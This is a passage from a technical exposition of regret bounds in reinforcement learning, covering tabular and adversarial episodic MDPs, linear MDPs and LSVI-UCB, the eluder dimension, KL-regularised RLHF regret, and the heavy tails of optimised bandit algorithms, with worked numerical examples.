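| Modified MVP (2023) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}\,\log^{5/2}K$ | none | none |
| MORE-UCBVI (2026) | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $H^3S^2A$ | $3\times10^7$ |

EULER, by Zanette and Brunskill, also has a bound that shrinks when the value of the next state varies little. MVP stands for Monotonic Value Propagation because its bonus ensures that raising the estimated values of the next states never lowers the estimate for the current one. Zhang and colleagues list a burn-in for EULER about an eighth as long as the one in the table, apparently because they left out a square when deriving it from the lower-order term.

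### Removing the burn-in

UCBVI computes its transition estimates and value estimates from the same data, and much of its burn-in comes from how its proof handles the resulting dependence. The modified MVP algorithm of Zhang and colleagues weakens that dependence by updating less often. It re-estimates the effect of an action in a given state and step only when the number of visits reaches a power of two, using only the data collected since the previous update.

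In a run of a million episodes, each of the 800 estimates in the example changes at most 20 times. The learner therefore changes its policy at most 16,000 times, whereas UCBVI recomputes its policy before every episode. Making fewer changes is itself an advantage when each new policy is expensive to deploy.

Zhang and colleagues call the record of which batch of data each estimate uses in each episode a profile. Suppose that the profile is fixed. The estimated values at step $h+1$ then depend only on data from later steps, so they are independent of the transitions observed at step $h$, and ordinary concentration inequalities apply. By the law of total variance, the variances add up to order $H^2K$ over the run. The proof must then allow for every possible profile. Because updates are so rare, there are at most $(4SAHK)^{SAH\log_2K+1}$ of them, and the logarithm of that number is of order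 $SAH$, apart from factors of $\log K$. The total error is therefore of order

$$\sqrt{H^2K \times SAH} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

If the same argument were applied to UCBVI, which updates after every episode, the number of possible profiles would grow exponentially with $K$ and the bound would be useless. But Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a lower bound for UCBVI in particular, so its burn-in may be only a weakness of the known proofs. They also note that removing the burn-in is still an open problem when the transitions are the same at every step.

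With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of modified MVP is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{H^3SAK\,\log^5\tfrac{SAHK}{\delta}},\; HK\Big\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this as optimal for every $K \ge 1$, but that is true only up to logarithmic factors, which are large here. In the example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a constant of 1, the bound stays trivial for about $3.6\times10^{10}$ episodes instead of 800. The constants in the proof by Chen and colleagues raise the number of episodes to about $3\times10^{15}$.

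### Q-learning and memory

All of these algorithms except UCB-Advantage are model-based, which means they estimate the transition probabilities. This may require storing a count for every state, action, step and next state, or $S^2AH$ numbers. Q-learning needs only one value estimate for each state, action and step, or $SAH$ numbers. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, Q-learning stores 80,000 value estimates, while a model-based algorithm may have to store 80 million counts.

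The optimistic version by Jin and colleagues updates an estimate as soon as it sees the result of an action. After the $n$th visit, which leads to state $s'$, it sets

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\big(r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_n\big), \qquad \eta_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}.$$

A plain average, with $\eta_n = 1/n$, would give early outcomes too much weight for too long. Those outcomes come with poor estimates of the next state's value, and the errors would multiply from step to step. With the larger $\eta_n$, the total weight of any one error in all later estimates is only $1+1/H$, so errors grow by a factor of at most $e$ over the episode.

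The larger $\eta_n$ also makes the estimates noisier. With 20 steps, the 100th outcome gets a weight of 0.175 instead of 0.01. An estimate from $N$ visits can be as noisy as a plain average of $N/(2H)$ visits, so the bonus grows by a factor of order $\sqrt H$. With Hoeffding bonuses, regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^5SAK})$. Bonuses based on the variance improve this to $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4SAK})$ for large $K$. This is still $\sqrt H$ times the best rate, or about 4.5 times in the example.

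UCB-Advantage removes that factor by splitting the next state's value into a reference value, which rarely changes, and a small correction. The learner can average the reference part over all its visits, so only the correction is noisy. The table shows how long the improvement can take to appear. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a successor that reduces the burn-in to order $SAH^9$, or about $2\times10^{13}$ episodes in the example, by fixing its reference values early. According to Chen and colleagues, no one knows whether an algorithm can combine Q-learning's memory savings with the best rate at every $K$.

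### Why a fixed logarithm costs regret

UCBVI's variance-based bonus is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\cdot\ell/N}$, where $\ell = \ln(K/\delta)$. Because $\ell$ is the same at every visit, it factors out of the sum of the bonuses, which is $\sqrt{\ell}$ times $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. A larger $\delta$ would make $\ell$ smaller but the confidence intervals would fail more often. When they fail, the only available bound on regret is $HK$, which adds $\delta HK$ to the expected regret. To keep this term small, $\delta$ must shrink as $K$ grows, so $\ell$ grows like $\ln K$.

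Zamir and colleagues argue that the bonus really is too large, and that a better proof would not remove the logarithm. Their evidence is UCB1, whose worst-case regret really does contain the extra logarithm that MOSS removes. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI (minimax optimal regret in expectation with UCBVI), brings a MOSS-style bonus to episodic problems. It plans exactly as UCBVI does, but after $n$ visits its bonus is the larger of

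$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{64\,\widetilde{\mathrm{Var}}}{n}\,\max\Big\{1,\ \ln\frac{B}{n\,\widetilde{\mathrm{Var}}}\Big\}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_2 = \frac{4096\,H^2S\,L}{n},$$

where $B = HK/(SA)$, $L = \ln(10HS^2AK^4)$, and $\widetilde{\mathrm{Var}}$ is a deliberately high estimate of the variance of the next state's value. The logarithm in $b_1$ falls to 1 as $n\,\widetilde{\mathrm{Var}}$ approaches $B$. The logarithm in $b_2$ does not shrink with $n$, but $b_2$ falls like $1/n$, so it affects only the lower-order term of the regret.

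### Controlling underestimates

With the smaller bonus, an estimate can fall below the true optimal value. The backward induction used to prove UCBVI's optimism then fails, because it requires the next step's estimates to be at least as high as the true optimal values. Zamir and colleagues instead bound how far the estimates can fall below those values.

They start with the average of $n$ independent observations, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and within $c$ of the true mean. To this average they add a MOSS-style bonus with the logarithm $\ln(1/(n\delta))$. The probability that the result is ever too low by $\Delta$ or more, at any sample size, is at most

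$$16\,\delta\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} + \frac{c}{\Delta}\Big).$$

Large shortfalls are rare, though small ones may be common. Since the inequality covers all sample sizes at once, there is no need to add up a failure probability for each. For the bonus in MORE-UCBVI, the average shortfall due to one action's transitions is at most of order $\mathrm{Var}/\sqrt B$.

A shortfall at one step also lowers the estimates at earlier steps. Zamir and colleagues prove that, except in a rare event, the shortfall at step $h$ is at most the new shortfall at that step plus $(1 + 1/(4H))$ times the average shortfall at the next step. These factors multiply to less than 1.3 over an episode, so the shortfall at the start is at most about 1.3 times the sum of the new shortfalls, each weighted by the probability that the best policy visits that state and step.

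Those weights depend on the true problem, not on the data, so bounding the average shortfall at each place separately is enough. A guarantee for all places at once would bring back a logarithm. The variances along the best policy's path sum to order $H^2$, so underestimates add at most about $H^2K/\sqrt B$ to the regret over $K$ episodes.

The bonuses themselves also add to the regret. If the learner tries an action $N$ times in a place where the variance is $q$, the main parts of its bonuses add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt B + qN/\sqrt B$. Summing over all $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step gives a total of order

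$$SAH\sqrt B + \frac{H^2K}{\sqrt B}.$$

A larger $B$ increases the first term by making the bonuses bigger. It decreases the second term, which also bounds the regret from underestimates. With $B = HK/(SA)$, both terms equal $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, and no logarithm is left. Without the variance inside the logarithm of $b_1$, the first term could be $H$ times larger.

Together with the lower-order terms, this gives the theorem:

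$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K)] \;\le\; O\Big(\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A\,(\log K)^2\Big).$$

The authors developed most of the proof ideas themselves and used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra to help remove factors of $\log H$ and $\log S$, and to check proofs and improve the writing.

The theorem bounds only the average regret over all possible runs, whereas the bound for modified MVP holds in any single run with high probability. The learner also has to know $K$ in advance. If it needs a good policy at the end, it can run the algorithm several times, pick a random policy from each run, test them and keep the best. Zamir and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best using on the order of $H^3SA\log(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. That matches another lower bound by Domingues and colleagues, but only for very small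 $\varepsilon$. In the example, where the total reward can be as high as 20, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 1/590.

Posterior sampling, the episodic version of Thompson sampling, also does without strict optimism. Before each episode, it draws one random problem from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that problem. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for any starting beliefs, the algorithm's average regret over problems drawn from those beliefs has the rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$. The bound still has logarithmic factors.

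### How long the best rate takes to appear

In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and with all constants set to 1, the bound for MORE-UCBVI is

$$566\sqrt K + 3{,}200{,}000\,(\ln K)^2.$$

The bound falls below $20K$ only after about $5\times10^7$ episodes, when the leading term is about 4 million and the other term is about a billion. The leading term exceeds the other only after about $3\times10^{13}$ episodes, so the improved rate has almost no effect on the bound before then.

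The bound for modified MVP has no lower-order term, but in this example its logarithmic factors keep it trivial for even longer. After a billion episodes, the bound for MORE-UCBVI is about 1.4 billion, or 7% of the largest possible regret, while the bound for modified MVP is still trivial. Both bounds would be larger with their actual constants, which this example sets to 1. In a run of a billion episodes, an action needs about 77 million visits in a given state and step before $b_2$ falls below 20, the largest possible value. With 40 state–action pairs at each step, the average is only 25 million visits. Zamir and colleagues say they could probably make the constants much smaller.

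### Regret that grows like log K

These are worst-case bounds, and regret can grow much more slowly when the best actions are clearly better than the others. The gap of an action in an episodic problem, as *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines it, is

$$\Delta_h(s,a) = V_h^*(s) - Q_h^*(s,a),$$

the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the medical example, the standard drug has a gap of 0.1 at the first visit. As in a bandit, an action with gap $\Delta$ adds regret in proportion to $\ln K/\Delta$.

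Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, proved that, with high probability, the regret of modified MVP is at most

$$\tilde O\bigg(\Big(\sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)>0}\frac{\min\{H^2\ln K,\,\mathcal V\}}{\Delta_h(s,a)} + \sum_{\Delta_h(s,a)=0}\frac{\min\{H^2,\,\mathcal V\}}{\Delta_{\min}} + SAH^4\max\{S,H\}\Big)\ln K\bigg),$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero gap and $\tilde O$ hides logarithms of everything except $K$. The quantity $\mathcal V$ measures randomness. It is the largest total variance that any policy can expect over an episode, given that the episode passes through some particular state at some particular step. In the combination lock, where every button has a fixed effect, $\mathcal V$ is zero and only the last term remains. The authors also proved a lower bound that matches the first sum up to logarithms.

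If every gap is about $\Delta$, $\mathcal V$ is about $H^2$ and the last term is negligible, this bound is smaller than $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ once $K$ exceeds roughly $H^3SA(\ln K)^2/\Delta^2$. In the running example with gaps of 0.1, that is about $1.8\times10^{10}$ episodes. The last term is not negligible there, however. If each state has one best action at each step and three others with gaps of 0.1, the two sums come to about 3.2 million and the last term is 128 million. With all constants set to 1, the gap-dependent bound then falls below the full bound for MORE-UCBVI only after about $4\times10^{12}$ episodes. Smaller gaps increase this number because the two sums grow with $1/\Delta$.

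This bound uses the variance conditional on reaching a state because rarely visited states matter more here than in worst-case bounds. If one episode in a thousand reaches a state, a billion episodes give a million visits. The square root of a million is 3% of the square root of a billion, but the logarithm of a million is two-thirds of the logarithm of a billion. Learning what to do in a rare state can therefore add nearly as much to logarithmic regret as learning what to do in a common one.

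Q-learning can also have logarithmic regret. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a bound of order $H^6SA/\Delta_{\min}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for the version with Hoeffding bonuses. This bound uses the smallest gap for every action, so a single near-tie anywhere makes it large. More recent work on the same algorithm uses the individual gaps.

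### Losses chosen by an adversary

In all of these results, the rewards follow fixed rules. In an adversarial MDP, an opponent chooses a new set of losses for every episode, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. The learner knows neither in advance, and it sees only the losses along its own path. Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus that of the best single policy for the whole run.

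In November 2026, Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, reached the best possible rate for this problem, up to logarithms. They write it as $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAT})$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, so in the usual symbols it becomes $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAK})$. This looks better than $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but their $S$ counts the states at different steps separately. Ten states at each of 20 steps count as 200. Replacing $S$ by $HS$ gives

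$$H\sqrt{HS\cdot AK} = \sqrt{H^3SAK},$$

the same rate as for fixed rewards. When the learner knows the transitions, the best rate converts to $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so having to learn them costs a factor of $\sqrt H$. The best earlier bounds for unknown transitions were larger than the new one by a factor of either $\sqrt{HS}$ or $H^{3/2}$, which are about 14 and 89 in the example.

EXP3, the randomised bandit algorithm, divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it. In an MDP, that probability depends on the unknown transitions. Earlier algorithms divided by an upper estimate of it, and the resulting error added a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$. Li and Tsuchiya instead spread each observed loss over later episodes. The loss starts with a weight of 1, and after each episode the algorithm reduces it by a fraction proportional to an estimate of the visiting probability. If that fraction is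 0.1, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. They add up to 10, so the total is the same as dividing the loss by 0.1. The algorithm needs only a fresh estimate of the probability after each episode, which it can get from the path it has just followed.

The other source of error is the difference between the estimated and true transitions. Li and Tsuchiya estimate the loss this difference causes and include it in the losses the algorithm uses to choose its next policy. Their proof requires the algorithm to ignore each transition until it has occurred a set number of times, then estimate its probability and never update that estimate. In the example, the set number is more than $10^{14}$.

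## LSVI-UCB: problems with too many states to count

The episodic bounds so far all grow with the number of states. A screen of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, can show $2^{100}$ images, or about $10^{30}$. If every image is a state, and an episode has 20 steps with 4 actions at each, the best possible rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ falls below the largest possible regret, $HK$, only after $HSA$ episodes, or about $10^{32}$. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for every $K$, which implies that before that many episodes, any learner loses a constant fraction of the available reward on some problem of this size.

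Such a learner would almost never see the same image twice, so it must use what it learned from some images to make predictions about others. This works only if the problem has structure that the images share. A useful regret bound then replaces $S$ with a measure of how complicated that structure is.

### Linear bandits

The simplest such structure is linear. In a linear bandit, each arm has $d$ known numbers, its feature vector $\phi$, and its average reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. The weights $\theta$ are unknown but the same for every arm, so each play also gives information about other arms. After playing arms with features $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ and receiving rewards $X_1,X_2,\dots$, the learner estimates the weights by least squares:

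$$\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_t \phi_t\phi_t^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_t \phi_t X_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes $\Lambda$ invertible. With high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence ellipsoid

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2,$$

where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the learner has tried often and wide in the others. The highest average reward that any weights in it give to an arm is

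$$\phi^\top\hat\theta + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

The second term is the bonus. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) interprets $m = 1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of samples in the direction $\phi$, so the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt m$, much as in an ordinary bandit.

Suppose the shop describes its page designs by two features, the size of the photo and the size of a discount banner. Of 99 visitors to a page with features (1, 0), 50 bought, and of 3 visitors to a page with features (0, 1), 2 bought. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated weights are 50/100 and 2/4, both 0.5. With $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, the learner computes:

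| Features | Visitors so far | Estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.404 | 1.104 |

The next visitor sees the mixed page, which nobody has seen before. That visit also reduces the (0, 1) page's bonus from 0.5 to 0.464.

As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, regret is at most twice the sum of the bonuses. A play with a large $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ adds a lot of information in the direction of $\phi$, so the sum of these quantities over $n$ plays is only of order $d$, up to logarithms. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the bonuses then add up to at most order $\beta\sqrt{dn}$, which gives a regret bound of $\tilde O(d\sqrt n)$ that does not depend on the number of arms. With a million arms, ten features and a million plays, $d\sqrt n$ is 10,000, while the ordinary bandit rate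 $\sqrt{An}$ is a million, the most the learner can lose.

### Linear MDPs

Jin and colleagues extended this idea to episodic problems. In a linear MDP, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in known features of the state and action:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The learner does not know $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. The definition is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and add up to 1. Each feature is then the probability that the next state is drawn from the corresponding one of $d$ hidden distributions. Suppose $d = 2$, and next states from the two distributions are worth 8 and 3 on average. An action with features (0.3, 0.7) leads to a state worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 on average.

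However many states there are, $d$ averages are enough to predict the value of the next state under any policy. The value of an action is therefore always a linear function of its features. The learner can't estimate $\mu_h$, which may involve infinitely many states, but it doesn't need to.

The algorithm is LSVI-UCB, where LSVI stands for least-squares value iteration. Like UCBVI, it works backwards from the last step before each episode, starting from $\bar Q_{H+1} = 0$. At step $h$ it does the following:

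1. For each earlier episode $i$, it adds the reward at step $h$ to the current estimate of what the next state was worth, $y_i = r_h(s_h^i,a_h^i) + \max_a \bar Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i,a)$.
2. It fits these totals by least squares, $w_h = \Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,y_i$.
3. It sets $\bar Q_h(s,a) = \min\{H,\ \phi(s,a)^\top w_h + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}\}$.

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest $\bar Q_h$. It evaluates $\bar Q_h$ only at states it has visited, so its running time does not depend on $S$.

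With $\beta$ of order $dH$, the regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ with high probability. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound falls below $HK$ after 400,000 episodes for 10 features and 20 steps, compared with $10^{32}$ episodes for the tabular rate on the small screen.

In a linear bandit, $\beta$ is only of order $\sqrt d$. It is larger here because Jin and colleagues' proof, like the simpler one for UCBVI, requires a confidence bound that holds for every value function the algorithm could produce. Specifying a value function takes a vector and a $d\times d$ matrix, or about $d^2$ numbers, and the error bound grows with the square root of that count.

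Jin and colleagues' bound depends heavily on the assumption that the problem is linear. If the true rewards and transition probabilities differ from linear ones by up to $\zeta$, the bound gains a term of order $\zeta dH^2K$, which grows in proportion to the number of episodes. In the example, an error of half a percent makes this term as large as $HK$, so the bound guarantees nothing. More data do not help, and the bonuses shrink just as they would if the model were right.

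### Reaching the best rate

The best possible regret rate for linear MDPs is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, up to logarithms. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reached it with an efficient algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022) independently reached the same leading rate in *VOQL*.

LSVI-UCB++ removes a factor of $\sqrt H$ by giving high-variance outcomes less weight in the regression. This works because the sum of the variances in an episode is limited. To remove a factor of $\sqrt d$, He and colleagues split the estimated value function into the optimal one and an error, as in the analysis of UCBVI. Only the error then needs a bound that holds for every function the algorithm might produce, and the error shrinks as data accumulate. The algorithm updates its policy only when the determinant of one of its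 matrices has doubled, which happens at most about $dH\log K$ times.

*Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (November 2026) greatly reduced the lower-order term. The table again uses 10 features and 20 steps, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes until it is below $HK$ | Episodes until it is below LSVI-UCB's |
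|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (2019) | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $4\times10^5$ | – |
| LSVI-UCB++ (2022) | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8$ | $1\times10^{16}$ | $5\times10^{26}$ |
| VA-LSVI-UCB++ (2026) | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^5H^4$ | $8\times10^8$ | $2\times10^{12}$ |

The oldest algorithm therefore has the best guarantee for the first two trillion episodes. The 2026 bound is much better when there is little randomness. If every action has a fixed effect, the bound's leading term vanishes and regret stays at order $d^5H^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the run lasts. Large gaps help too. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that LSVI-UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps if the gaps have a positive minimum.

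### Why realisability is not enough

The linear MDP assumption restricts the transition probabilities between all states. A weaker assumption is realisability, which here means only that the optimal action values $Q_h^*(s,a)$ are linear in the features. Realisability is enough for the $d\sqrt n$ bound in a bandit, but in episodic problems a learner can need exponentially many episodes with this assumption alone.

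*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved this even for problems in which the best action is better than every other by at least 1/24. Its example has $m$ actions and $m$ ordinary states, where $m$ grows exponentially with $d$. One secret action is best in every ordinary state. Any other action moves the learner to another ordinary state with probability at most 1/2, and otherwise to a dead end. Before the last step, the rewards of these other actions contain no information about the secret one.

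The learner can therefore discover the secret action only by guessing it or by reaching the last step outside the dead end. With 20 steps, the chance of reaching the last step without the secret action is at most about one in 500,000. Guessing is also very unlikely to work, because ten thousand features allow about $10^{15}$ actions. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best takes at least $2^{c\min\{d,H\}}$ samples, for some constant $c > 0$.

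The learner cannot fit $Q_h^*$ directly by linear regression, because observing samples of it would require acting optimally after step $h$, which the learner does not yet know how to do. In a linear MDP, the expected next value is linear in the features for any value function, including a poor estimate, so a linear model remains correct when the learner regresses on its own estimates. A version of this property, called Bellman completeness, requires that for every function in the learner's class, the immediate reward plus the expected next value under that function is also in the class.

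With a simulator that can start from any state at any step, the learner no longer needs exponentially many samples, provided the gaps are not tiny. In the example, the learner could go straight to the last step, where the rewards are linear in the features, and work out the secret action from about $d$ well-chosen queries. Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which learning without a simulator takes a polynomial number of episodes. One limits how unevenly a policy's losses are spread over states, and the other limits how often extreme feature values occur.

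*Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear* (Weisz, 2023) showed that realisability for every policy, not just the best one, is also enough to learn from polynomially many episodes, but its algorithm takes too much computation to run. Bellman completeness for linear functions is also enough, and *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first algorithm for this case that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of actions.

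### The eluder dimension

For models that are not linear, a common measure of complexity is the eluder dimension. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of functions that the learner considers possible, and let $z_1,z_2,\dots$ be the inputs it sees. The uncertainty at input $z_t$ is

$$U_t = \sup_{f,g\in\mathcal F}\frac{|f(z_t)-g(z_t)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}(f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}} .$$

$U_t$ is large when two functions nearly agree on all the past inputs but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest possible total of $\min\{1,U_t^2\}$ over any sequence of $n$ inputs. It measures how often the value at a new input can remain uncertain given the past inputs. For linear functions, $U_t$ is at most about $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, and the eluder dimension is of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

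A class of functions can have a large eluder dimension even when the logarithm of its size is small. Suppose a safe has a million possible codes, and the class has one function for each code, which equals 1 for that code and 0 for the others. The natural logarithm of the number of functions is only about 14, but the eluder dimension is about a million, because trying a wrong code rules out only that code.

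### Regret in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give responses that people rate highly. Theorists usually treat it as a bandit in which each play starts with a prompt $x$ and the model's response $a$ is the action. The policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each response. To keep it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training, the objective subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence:

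$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E\big[R(x,a)\big] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}$. Regret is the learner's total shortfall in $J$ relative to that policy.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most order

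$$\eta\, d_E \log(n|\mathcal R|/\delta)$$

after $n$ prompts, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of possible reward functions and $d_E$ is its eluder dimension. The bound does not depend on gaps, whereas an ordinary bandit has a worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$.

The penalty makes the loss proportional to the square of the learner's error. Suppose there are two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\eta = 1$. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. If the learner misjudges the difference in reward by 0.1, its probabilities shift slightly and it loses about 0.001. With an error of 0.01, it loses only about 0.00001. The squared error shrinks like $1/m$ after $m$ samples, so the total loss grows logarithmically, like the sum of $1/m$.

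But this regret leaves out a large loss of reward. The best policy in the example has zero regret by definition, yet it gives the worse response to about 269 of every 1,000 prompts. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret in this sense may not have the best ordinary regret. With $A$ arms and $n$ plays, they prove that regret is $\tilde O(\eta A\log^2 n)$ when $\eta$ is below $\sqrt{n/A}$ and $\tilde O(\sqrt{An})$ above it, with nearly matching lower bounds. For two arms and 100,000 plays, the logarithmic advantage therefore ends at an $\eta$ of about 224.

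*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner can do without bonuses. In each round, a person sees two responses, one from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and says which is better. The algorithm then fits a model of the preferences and adopts the best policy under that model. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any response is between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times the reference probability, so the learner keeps trying every response that the reference policy might give. Regret is again logarithmic in $n$, but the bound has a factor of $e^\eta$, which is 2.7 for $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\eta = 10$.

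*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) removes the exponential factor by assuming that the data cover all the relevant features. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves logarithmic regret for a family of other penalties. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) bounds the regret of a greedy method by a constant for all $n$, under conditions that rule out arbitrarily small nonzero losses.

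### How training differs from the theorems

The logarithmic bounds of Zhao and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues assume the learner can compute the exact best policy for its current estimates after every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the formula for the best policy sums over all of them. Practical methods instead adjust the model's parameters in small steps, and the theorems do not show that this reaches the required policy. The theorems also assume the learner finds the best-fitting reward or preference function in its class each time.

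The bound also assumes realisability, meaning that the class contains the true reward or preference function. It is useful only if the eluder dimension is small. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with linear functions, which are far simpler than a large neural network. Their version for tasks with several steps, such as a conversation, also requires Bellman completeness.

Zhao and colleagues also assume that every response receives its true reward plus random noise that averages to zero. In the usual form of RLHF, developers instead train a reward model on human preferences and then optimise the policy against it. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of response, training on more prompts does not correct the error. A policy can have no regret under the reward model and still perform poorly by the standards of the people who supplied the preferences.

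Even with a correct reward function, the KL penalty prevents the best policy from ruling out any response that the reference policy might give. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, $\eta = 5$, and the reference policy gives a dangerous response to one prompt in 1,000. The policy with zero regret still gives a dangerous response to at least 6 prompts in a million.

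## Rare runs with very large regret

A bound on expected regret does not rule out rare disastrous runs. Suppose a learner makes 100,000 plays on two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. If one run in 10,000 plays the worse arm almost throughout, that run has a regret of about 10,000 but adds only about 1 to the average. The leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound is 26 here, so the extra 1 would be easy to miss.

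In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) proved that algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins bound must have rare runs with very large regret, and worked out roughly how common these runs are.

### A tail that falls like 1/x

Let $N_2$ be the number of times that a single run plays the second-best arm. Its average grows like $C\ln n$ for some constant $C$, so by Markov's inequality the probability that $N_2$ exceeds $x$ is at most about $C\ln n/x$. Markov's inequality is usually very loose. Fan and Glynn showed that it is nearly exact here. If an algorithm attains the Lai–Robbins constant on every problem in a suitable family, then for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

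$$\frac{\ln \Pr(N_2 > x)}{\ln x} \;\to\; -1 \qquad\text{for all } x \text{ from } n^{\gamma} \text{ to } (1-\gamma)\,n,$$

as $n$ grows. Each of these plays costs the same gap, so regret has the same kind of tail. A loss ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, and this continues up to any fixed fraction of the largest possible loss.

The theorem describes probabilities on a logarithmic scale, so it fixes only the power of $x$. Both $100/x$ and $1/(x\ln x)$ satisfy it, but at $x$ = 10,000 the first is one in 100 and the second is one in 92,000. A user therefore can't work out from the theorem how likely a disaster is in a particular run.

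A tail like this is compatible with a small average. Take a quantity $X$ that never exceeds $n$, with $\Pr(X > x) = 1/x$ for $x$ between 1 and $n$. The average of a positive quantity is the area under its tail curve, so

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = 1 + \int_1^n \frac{dx}{x} = 1 + \ln n .$$

For $n$ = 100,000, the average is 12.5. Half of the outcomes are below 2. Only one in a thousand exceeds 1,000, but these outcomes account for 45% of the average.

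In a real bandit problem, typical runs already have about as much regret as the Lai–Robbins leading term. Runs with very large regret can add only a smaller-order amount to the average, so the probability of regret above $x$ must fall slightly faster than a constant divided by $x$. The difference is too small to show on the logarithmic scale. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1 and a gap of 0.1, a central limit theorem that Fan and Glynn quote from their earlier work gives a typical run of 100,000 plays a regret of about 230, with a standard deviation of about 96. A regret of 8,000 is about 80 standard deviations above that. It would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, but the normal approximation does not describe these rare runs.

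### An unlucky start

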